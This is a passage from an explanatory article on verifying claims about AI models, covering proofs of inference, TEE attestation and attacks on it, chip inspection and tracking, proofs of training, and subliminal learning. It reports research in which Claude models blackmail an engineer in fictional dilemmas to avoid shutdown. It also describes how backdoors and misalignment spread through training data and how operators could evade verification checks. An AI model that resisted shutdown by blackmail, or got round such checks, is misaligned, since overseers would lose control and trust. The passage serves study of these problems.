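δ = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓₜ + T gₜ),

which is zero when the tokens match. Harmless differences in arithmetic occasionally swap two tokens whose totals were almost equal, which makes δ small. A different model will more often choose a token that the genuine one ranks well below its favourite, which makes δ large. The checker averages δ over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

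In experiments with an honest operator, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the test almost perfectly distinguished honest operators from those that had quantized the weights to 4 bits each. Small changes were harder to detect when the operator and the checker used different graphics processors, because the harmless differences were then larger. The test adds no overhead for the operator.

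DiFR's guarantee is statistical and applies to a batch of output, not to each word. An operator could stay under the threshold by changing only a few tokens and choosing substitutes that scored almost as highly under the genuine model. The checker also needs the model's weights, so if the model is private, the hospital has to rely on an auditor to whom the developer has given a copy.

### What a perfect proof still assumes

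Even if the hospital pays for a full proof and it passes, the tiny probabilities of error depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Wang's system assumes that discrete logarithms are too hard to compute, but a large quantum computer could compute them. Xia and colleagues say that systems built on hash functions, such as Sable, are plausibly safe from quantum computers.

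Such assumptions can fail without much warning. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. According to the statement, the weaknesses do not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers, though both companies moved their own switch to those standards up to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The joint statement names no algorithms, so readers cannot tell from it whether any proof of inference depends on an affected one.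 If one does, an operator that knew of the weakness might be able to forge proofs, and the stated odds of one in 10³⁷ would no longer hold.

The proof system can also be unsound. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that a proof system of a kind in practical use could accept proofs of false statements. Their attack, which worked on programs designed for the purpose, exploited the step that replaces the checker's random choices with hashes. Security arguments for that step usually treat the hash function as if it were perfectly random, as Solberg's does, although no real hash function is.

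The code must also be correct. Sable's arithmetic wraps around to zero after about 2.1 billion. An equation can hold in this arithmetic but be false for ordinary numbers, so the checking program must also confirm that no value has exceeded the limit. Solberg constructed two forgeries that exploit the wraparound. Sable rejects both, but a version with slightly looser limits would have accepted them. Anthropic used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement it. The hospital only has to worry about the checking program, because a bug in the operator's proving software might stop a true proof from passing but could not make a sound checker accept a false one.

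The hospital also needs the right commitment. If somebody computes a commitment from a cheaper model's weights and publishes it under M's name, every proof about the cheaper model will pass. Anchuri and colleagues assume that somebody computed the commitment correctly when training ended. When the weights are public, anyone can download them and recompute a plain commitment like Sable's. When they are private, the hospital has to trust the developer or find an auditor who has examined the weights and computed the commitment from the same files. It should also check that other customers see the same commitment, since a developer could otherwise give the auditor one model and the hospital another.

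### What the provider still controls

A proof covers the input the model received, which may differ from what the hospital typed. Providers often add instructions before a user's message, and these could include a preference for one manufacturer's drugs. If the check uses the exact text the hospital sent, an added instruction will make it fail. But Wang's system can also hide the input from the checker, and a provider that wants to keep its instructions secret would have reason to use that option. The hospital would then know that M produced the answer, but not what input M received.

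Other software can come between M and the hospital. Miao and colleagues list hidden prompts, added search results, extra tools and changes to the finished response. A second model could choose which records M receives or rewrite M's output. A proof would expose the rewriting only if the hospital compared the text it received with the text in the proof. If the provider chooses the seed, it can also run M repeatedly with different seeds and return whichever answer it prefers, with a valid proof attached. Solberg prevents this by having the customer supply part of the seed.

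Zero-knowledge proofs hide the developer's weights from the hospital, but they do not stop the provider from seeing the patient's record. In NanoZK, the provider reads the record as plain text, as it would in an ordinary cloud service, and the proof does not limit how long the provider keeps a copy or how it uses the record. A proof about one answer also does not restrict later answers, because the provider can publish a new commitment under the same product name. The hospital will notice the change only if its software checks the commitment each time.

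Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, separate two doubts a user may have: whether the program ran as claimed, and whether it does what the user wants. Proofs of inference address only the first, because they identify the weights without showing how those weights behave. If somebody planted a backdoor in M before the developer made the commitment, a dose that the backdoor produced would still come with a valid proof.

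## Must the chip maker be trusted?

A full proof of inference takes many times more computation than producing the answer, and the cloud operator still sees the patient's record. Chips with a trusted execution environment (TEE) offer a check that needs less computation and also protects the record. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out the machine's other software, including the software the operator's staff use to manage the machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE lets one company, such as Microsoft, run the chip while another, such as Intel, secures it and the customer controls the data.

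The hospital cannot see the chip, so it needs evidence that its records are going to a genuine TEE running the right software. The chip provides this evidence through attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running.

### How attestation works

Attestation depends on digital signatures. A signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one with the public key. In simplified form, the steps are:

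1. At manufacture, the chip maker puts a different secret key in each chip. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the operator loads the software that runs M, the chip hashes it to get a short fingerprint, m, called a measurement. The measurement identifies M only if it covers the weights as well as the program.
3. The hospital sends a random number, r, so that the operator cannot reuse an old statement.
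4. The software in the TEE creates a new public key, p, for encrypted messages. The chip signs m, r and p together.
5. The hospital checks the signature with the chip's public key, then checks the certificate for that key, then the certificate of whoever signed it. This chain ends at the chip maker's root key, which the hospital simply accepts.
6. The hospital compares m with the measurement it expects. If they match, it uses p to encrypt the patient's record so that only the software in the TEE can read it.

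| Step | Whom the hospital trusts | What would break the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip | The chip maker and its factories | Somebody keeps a copy of the key |
| Measurement | The chip maker | The chip reports software other than what is running |
| Signed statement | The chip maker, and anyone who can touch the server | Somebody extracts the key |
| Certificate chain | The chip maker, as keeper of the root key | The maker certifies a key that is not in a genuine chip |
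| Comparison | Whoever wrote, reviewed and built the software | The expected measurement belongs to harmful software |

Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own keys and certificates. The hospital therefore usually has to trust two chip makers, Nvidia for the GPU and Intel or AMD for the main processor, and a failure at either can break the guarantee.

If every check passes, the hospital knows that somebody with a certified key signed a statement about software m after receiving r. If the key has never left the chip, m is running in a genuine TEE.

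The hospital may still not know where the chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares the three largest cloud companies. On Google's standard service for such machines, the statement does not tie the chip to a Google building. The engineer could run Google's published start-up software in a basement and get a statement that looks the same. Microsoft adds a signature confirming that the machine is in its cloud, but the chip measures a layer of Microsoft's software that outsiders cannot match to the published source code. Amazon's Nitro system has no hardware memory encryption of this kind, and Amazon itself signs the statement. The engineer concludes that customers of all three are trusting the operator.

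### An attack for under $1,000

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the equipment can be built from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000.

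Anyone with a chip's attestation key can sign false statements with it. The researchers forged an Intel statement containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. Nvidia's GPU protection relies on the TEE in the main processor, so they could also run AI workloads outside any TEE and still pass Nvidia's check. A dishonest cloud operator could use this kind of attack to show the hospital a valid attestation while reading every record and running a cheaper model.

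The attacker needs physical access to the server and, as Schneier notes, control of its operating system. These requirements rule out a stranger on the internet but not a cloud operator, who meets both.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice on the attack, repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, meaning Intel does not design the product to resist them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Schneier replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against."

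Who is right depends on whom the customer fears. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, modern TEEs are meant to protect against attackers even when they fully control the system's software. That is valuable against a hacker who has broken into the cloud company, or an administrator with no physical access to the servers. But the hospital also wanted protection from the operator as a company, which owns the building and employs the technicians who repair the servers.

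Armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance make a hardware attack difficult at a large data centre such as Google's. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that an attack there would involve a chain of people, any of whom might leave traces or talk. A small company renting out a few servers could carry out the attack in a back room. An attestation is therefore much stronger evidence when the hospital knows who houses the chip.

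### What has changed since the attack

According to the essay, Intel cannot fix the weakness with an update, so it will last as long as the affected chips do. The most promising remedy is Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a particular chip. Resetting the chip to its factory state gives it a new identity and voids the old endorsements. A verifier who requires a current endorsement would then reject statements forged under the old identity. Intel had published the design but not the tools when the essay appeared.

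Endorsements would expose the forger in a basement, who could not get Google's signature, but not a forgery by Google itself. The hospital would therefore have to trust the operator, although the TEE was meant to remove that need.

Comparing answers from several operators would still expose a false dose if one operator is honest, but it makes the record harder to keep secret. Each operator holds the record, so secrecy is an N of N arrangement, in which all N operators must avoid leaking it.

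Chip makers can also fail their customers by mistake. CacheWarp, a 2023 attack listed in a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, defeated part of AMD's protection using software alone. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, so an attacker could load malicious microcode. Makers can usually fix flaws like these with updates, and customers can refuse attestations from chips that haven't been updated.

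A dishonest maker is harder to guard against. It could keep copies of the keys or certify a false key, and the hospital's checks would all still pass. The Ritual engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys for the processors they sell. If so, a government could order them to hand the keys over.

### Why a buyer cannot inspect the chip

If the hospital bought its own servers, it would no longer have to trust the cloud operator, but it would still have to trust the chip maker unless it could check the chips. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an engineer known for designing open hardware, has argued since 2019 that checking chips is much harder than checking software.

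Chips are hard to inspect partly because they have so many parts. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and checking one per second would take about 6,600 years. Automated microscopes are much faster, but inspectors need a correct design to compare the images with, and Nvidia keeps its designs secret.

Detailed inspection usually destroys the chip, because a laboratory grinds or etches away one layer at a time and photographs each with an electron microscope.

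Even then, some changes are hard to see. In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni, Paar and Burleson showed how to sabotage a random number generator based on Intel's design by altering only its dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts electricity. The wires and transistors kept their shapes, and the generator passed its built-in tests, but an attacker could guess its output. Another team later made such changes visible with an electron microscope, after stripping away the layers above them.

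Huang most emphasizes the gap between the chip that was inspected and the chip in use. A computer can take a program's fingerprint immediately before running it, but there is no equivalent for a chip. If the laboratory destroyed the chip it examined, the one in the server is a different chip. If the laboratory examined the chip without destroying it, someone could still have tampered with it on the way to the hospital, even if the maker was entirely honest. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff opening parcels of network equipment in transit, installing implants and resealing the parcels.

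Chip making resembles the compiling step in Thompson's attack, with the design as the source code and the factory as the compiler. Wheeler's remedy does not work for chips, because no two factories produce ones that are identical atom for atom.

### Open designs, imaging and sampling

Engineers have partial answers to each of these difficulties. One is OpenTitan, a security chip whose design anyone can read. Inspectors can compare a chip with the published design, and outsiders can look for mistakes in it, but publishing a design does not show that the factory followed it.

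Non-destructive imaging could narrow that gap. In 2017, researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute used X-rays to image part of an Intel processor in three dimensions, resolving details of about 15 nanometres. They needed a particle accelerator, and the piece was about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Huang has developed a cheaper method that uses infrared light, which passes through silicon. It can examine a suitably packaged chip from behind while the chip sits on its circuit board. But the light has a wavelength of about 1,000 nanometres, too long to show individual transistors in a modern chip. The method can still confirm the layout of larger blocks, which limits how much extra circuitry an attacker could add unnoticed.

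Buyers can also destroy a few chips to learn about the rest. If a fraction f of a large batch has been altered, and the laboratory can recognise an altered chip, the chance that n randomly chosen chips include at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling therefore works well against a maker that alters chips wholesale, if the buyer chooses the sample, but badly against a targeted attack. If somebody alters only the eight GPUs in a batch of 100,000 that are going to one hospital, the same sample has about a 2.4% chance of including any of them.

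In a 2025 essay, Buterin argued for combining such methods, with openness and verifiability at every level from the chip to the application. He accepted that this is not realistic for everything and proposed starting where security matters most, such as in health care.

The fastest AI chips are poor candidates for open, inspectable designs, because their buyers pay for speed and their makers guard the designs. But the hospital could check zero-knowledge proofs on a slow, open chip that it can inspect, because checking them takes little computing power. It could then know that M produced a dose while trusting only this much simpler chip on its own premises, not the maker of the operator's GPUs. The hospital would still have to trust the maker of a TEE as long as it relies on one to keep the patient's record from the operator.

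### The H20 dispute

A buyer who cannot inspect a chip can ask the maker what is in it. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia denied its hardware contained back doors.

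The denial could not settle much. By Bayes' rule, a denial changes the odds that there is a back door as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(denial if there is a back door) / P(denial if there is none).

A company would almost certainly deny having a secret back door whether or not it had one, so a denial barely changes the odds that one exists. Nvidia could also deny a back door sincerely and be mistaken, since other companies manufacture its chips.

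None of this is evidence that the H20 has a back door. Nvidia had no practical way to disprove the regulator's suspicion, so the suspicion could persist even if it was unfounded. Nvidia could hand over its complete designs, but that would give Chinese engineers some of its most valuable secrets, and they would still have to verify that the chips matched the designs. A Chinese buyer could switch to a domestic chip, but would then have to trust that chip's maker.

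### Checking where chips are

US lawmakers have the opposite worry, that Nvidia's chips reach China without anyone knowing. Location checks are meant to detect this. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t and light travels at speed c, the chip's distance d satisfies

d ≤ ct / 2.

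A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the landmark. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. The result still depends on the secret key that identifies the chip, because if somebody extracted the key, a computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

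Members of both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House in May 2025 to require checks on exported chips. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

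The bill has since become part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 9, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version included it and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Beijing had objected in July to attaching this and two other chip bills, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

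U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the House in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination. The department can choose methods including location checks through a landmark server, on-site audits, and written assurances from a US company that controls the chips. The amendment does not direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes or a kill switch, which would disable a chip remotely. But it does not forbid chip makers from building in a kill switch, so it gives a suspicious Chinese buyer little reassurance.

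Nvidia acted before the law required it to. Its location software, now called Fleet Intelligence, was initially optional for customers, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs will have to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*, reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that its records are used in US government audits. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the software estimates location from attestation data and the delay in signals to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia also uses its own attestation service to confirm the GPUs' integrity.

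The US government would therefore rely on Nvidia's keys, software and servers to learn where Nvidia's customers keep their chips. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that senators questioned Nvidia's export compliance at a hearing in early December, where its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

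An inspector who visits a data centre and counts the chips depends much less on Nvidia. But *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first.

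## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

The second claim on the hospital's list, that the developer trained M as stated, contains three smaller claims:

1. The developer used the data it lists.
2. It used no other data.
3. The stated training steps, applied to that data, turned known starting weights into M.

The hospital cares most about the second, because the developer promised to leave certain patients' records out. The finished model offers only limited evidence about this. Models temporarily fit the text they have just trained on better than other text, so investigators can look for signs that a developer used a particular document. But Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that finding signs of the listed data does not rule out undeclared data.

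The third claim, if fully established, settles the other two. If every step in a record starts from the weights that the previous step produced, and the last step produces M, the developer could not have trained on anything else between steps.

### Replaying parts of the training

At each step, the training program adjusts the weights using a gradient, which shows how the error on a batch of examples would respond to a small change in each weight. Many programs also keep a running summary of past gradients, called the optimizer state, which affects later adjustments.

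In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data was used between one copy and the next. A verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training, and checks that the result is close to the saved copy. The verifier has to allow some difference because results vary slightly between processors.

Later attacks exploited that allowance. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG* that many replay checks reduce the difference between two sets of weights to a single distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights. They built an attack that altered selected predictions and left overall test scores almost unchanged. It got past proof-of-learning even when the verifier had saved weights for every step.

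The proposed method compares gradients, using the full distribution of differences instead of a single distance. It caught every attack tested, even when the developer saved evidence only once every 2,000 steps, and it added 14.3% to the computation. However, it relies on a committee of verifiers with an honest majority and on someone setting the allowance for differences honestly. It does not cover tampering with the optimizer state. The committee also needs the training data for any interval it replays, which may be a problem for private data such as medical records.

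### Proving every step

Zero-knowledge proofs use exact arithmetic, so they need no allowance for rounding. They can keep the data and weights hidden, but not the training method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the proof or the program that checks it essentially contains the method, which is often a trade secret.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. A proof of inference covers one run of the model, while a proof of training has to cover a run, the gradient calculation and the weight adjustment for every training step. The first practical proofs, published by Garg and colleagues in 2023, handled only logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of training for deep learning, the method behind modern AI models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues,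 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights.

For language models, researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A common shortcut called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one LoRA step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself takes. Proving 1,000 steps one after another would take 34 to 69 hours at that rate.

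Training a large model from scratch adjusts all of its weights over many steps. An April 2026 review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, concluded that cryptographic proofs of training still require research and development.

### A signed record with random checks

Liu and Sharma's method, published in September 2026, returns to replay but makes it much cheaper. For each training step, their software does the following on the developer's own machines:

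1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch of data.
2. The developer's program carries out the step, and the software records fingerprints of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The software hashes what it has recorded, and the result decides whether to replay the step. In the tests, it replayed 1% of steps.
4. For a replay, the software restores the earlier weights, runs the declared step itself and compares the results.
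5. It signs the record, using a new key each time, and includes a hash of the previous record. Nobody can then remove or reorder records without breaking the chain.

The software records the results before choosing which steps to replay, so the developer cannot limit cheating to the steps that won't be checked. When training ends, the verifier checks that the chain begins with the right starting weights, that each step starts where the last one finished, and that the final fingerprint matches M. These checks take much less work than repeating the training.

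The record also contains a hash of every short run of consecutive words in the data. The hospital could use these hashes to check whether a patient's file is in the data without seeing the rest. A hash only matches exact text, so this check would miss a reworded file.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest model, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. When they added, removed or swapped as much data as earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, the checks detected the change almost every time.

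The attestation engine, the software that holds the secret keys and signs the records, must still be trusted, and it runs on a machine that the developer controls. The mathematical proofs assume that it runs inside a system that proves its own execution. To save time, the working version instead uses scrambled code that is meant to be hard to read or alter, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge its behaviour.

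As with secure chips, the developer under suspicion owns the machine that holds the secret key, but scrambled code lacks even a chip's physical protection. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent try to forge a record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit. A developer with a strong motive could spend months trying.

The guarantee also does not cover the starting weights, so if the developer began with an existing model, the record leaves out whatever that model had already learned. A complete record of one training run also cannot show that the developer did not carry out another in secret, which matters most between rival states.

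### How many false steps would escape?

Suppose the software replays each step with probability q, and that a replay always exposes a false step. The chance that k false steps all escape is then

(1 − q)ᵏ.

If each training step has a 1% chance (q) of being replayed, random replay misses all of 500 false steps about 0.7% of the time, but it misses a single false step 99% of the time. Destroying a sample of chips to inspect them also usually misses an isolated case.

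A single altered training step could be enough to do harm. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that a small number of documents can alter a large model's behaviour, and one step can process many documents. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the training run, so the software had many chances to catch it. If a developer put all of it into one step, there would be only a 1% chance of that step being replayed. Later training might weaken the effect of a single step, though.

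The formula also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt. A developer with a 0.7% chance of escaping detection would succeed after about 150 runs on average if it could secretly discard the runs in which it was caught. The method therefore requires developers to register each attempt in advance and counts abandoned runs as failures.

Liu and Sharma's own bound is weaker than the simple formula because they do not assume that a replay always exposes a false step. To save time, the software doesn't compare all the weights after a replay. It compares their fingerprints, plus one weight chosen at random. The fingerprint comes from multiplying the weights by a fixed set of numbers and hashing the results, and some changes to the weights would leave it the same. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change has to alter at least a certain number of weights, g. If the model has N weights, the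 randomly chosen one exposes the change with probability at least g/N. Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the probability that k false steps escape is then at most

(1 − qg/N)ᵏ.

For example, if a model has 100 million weights, g is 100 and q is 1%, the bound for 500 false steps is 99.9995%, compared with 0.7% under the simple formula. The proof therefore provides almost no guarantee against a developer who can craft changes that the fingerprint misses.

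Experiments suggest that this is difficult. Ordinary cheating changes the fingerprint, and in the tests the software caught altered data almost exactly as often as predicted. When Liu and Sharma searched for harmful changes that would leave the fingerprint of a 100-million-weight model intact, the fingerprint still exposed every attempt they report. This is encouraging evidence about the attacks they tried, but a proof would also cover attacks nobody has thought of.

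### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each step by not proving the training at all. Their October 2026 paper calls zkLLMPoT a "proof of training", but what it proves is how well the finished model scores on a test:

1. The auditor decides what to measure, such as how well the model predicts medical text.
2. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights.
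3. The auditor then chooses the test passages, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them.
4. The developer runs the model on the passages and proves the score without revealing the weights.

Proving and checking take the same time however long the training took. For a 512-token test, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times are totals of separately measured operations. Checking takes less than half a second.

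A developer who had copied M from a competitor, or trained it on the forbidden records, could produce an equally valid proof. The auditor could look for the records by choosing one as a test passage, because a model that predicts a passage unusually well may have memorised it. But the score does not prove whether the developer used the record. Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

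### Traits that pass through meaningless data

Suppose the hospital could get a perfect training record and read all the data. It might hope to learn whether M would favour one manufacturer's drugs. If the data contained nothing about that manufacturer, such a bias would seem unlikely.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, weakens that inference. They told one model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too, although the data contained no references to them.

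Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with other animals in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. They kept only replies made up entirely of numbers and trained students on 100,000 of them. When asked what animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of their answers and students of a cat-hating teacher in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it. Even somebody who knew what the teacher had been told could not have reliably predicted what the student would learn.

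Other traits, some more worrying, can pass between models this way too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors transferred, as did skill at counting letters, with accuracy rising from about 27% to 59.8%. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026), students picked up harmful behaviour from misaligned teachers, which are models whose behaviour conflicts with what their developers intend. In one version of the experiment, filtering out misaligned answers removed 15 to 20% of the training examples, but the students ended up just as misaligned as those trained without the filter.

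Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on the LoRA shortcut. Their training raised the share of answers that named wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. But the share fell to about 13% when they removed the standard instructions that had accompanied the numbers in training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, reports that training all the weights can transfer traits if researchers adjust the teacher's internal activity directly instead of giving it instructions.

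The effect is also much stronger when the teacher and student started as the same model. The letter-counting skill did not pass to a student built on a different model, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the evidence for transfer between different models as decent but the effect as weak. The hospital should therefore ask which model wrote any machine-made training data, because a hash of the text would not identify that model.

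*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) states that people cannot see the patterns by inspecting the data. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites methods for finding the parts of a dataset that carry a hidden trait, and Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student by comparing its weights with the original model's. The hospital would need such tools as well as the record.

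### Lessons that spread

Training data can have unexpected effects even when people can easily understand it, unlike the meaningless-looking data in subliminal learning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class learned to write similar code but did not become broadly malicious. An auditor who checked only the code could not have told the two cases apart.

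Developers also want good behaviour to spread, and they have the same difficulty predicting when it will. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers further trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured each copy's average rate of misbehaviour across three such tests.

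| Additional training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of Claude behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which Claude also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
| 3 million tokens of Claude advising users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

Claude behaved well in every example in the second and third rows, but the results differed by a factor of five. The data in the last two rows would also look alike to most readers. Most of the improvement came from the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have.

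In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary conversations.

Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. An auditor who saw these examples in a training record, along with the good test results, might wrongly conclude that the developer had fixed the problem.

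### How far does the data predict the values?

Some experiments show that people can predict a model's values from its training data, at least in simple cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on identical conversations about cheese, in which the model preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. As the researchers had predicted, the first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics.

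They also used the method on a more serious problem, misbehaviour in dilemmas like Anthropic's. Training on documents that explain the intended values, combined with ordinary training on good behaviour, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

The cheese experiment also shows why a partial record can mislead. An auditor who saw only the conversations about cheese could not have known which of the two values a model would learn, because that data was the same for both. The hospital would need a record of the whole training history, including any model the developer started from.

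Predictions like these usually concern the direction of an effect in a setting the researchers designed, and rarely its strength or limits. Kutasov and colleagues chose their own data and knew exactly what was in it, but several of their results surprised them, and they write that gaps in their understanding limit their ability to predict how the methods will work in new settings. A hospital reading somebody else's data would be in a worse position. Repeating the training exactly would not help, because it would only produce M's weights again.

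The record would be more useful after something had gone wrong. If doctors noticed that M favoured one manufacturer, investigators could search the training data, which the developer had committed to before anybody knew what to hide. They might find advertising among the medical texts, or numbers written by a model with the same bias. With enough funding, they could then train a copy without the suspect data to see whether the bias disappeared.

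## Can an AI system be proved safe?

The third claim on the hospital's list is that M obeys rule R and never suggests more than the maximum dose. Nobody can test M on every possible patient record. If a record is 1,000 tokens long and each token has 100,000 possible values, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible records. A mathematical proof can cover all of them at once, just as we can prove in one line that no even number above 2 is prime.

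### Proofs that a machine can check

Proof checking works well in mathematics. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a reader doesn't need to trust the author or even follow the argument. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians rushed to check the proof with a checking program that Breitner had just created.

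Lean can also check proofs about software. In a March 2026 talk, Lean's creator described how a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input (de Moura (2026), in *Lean*). Such proofs used to take people years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

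People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

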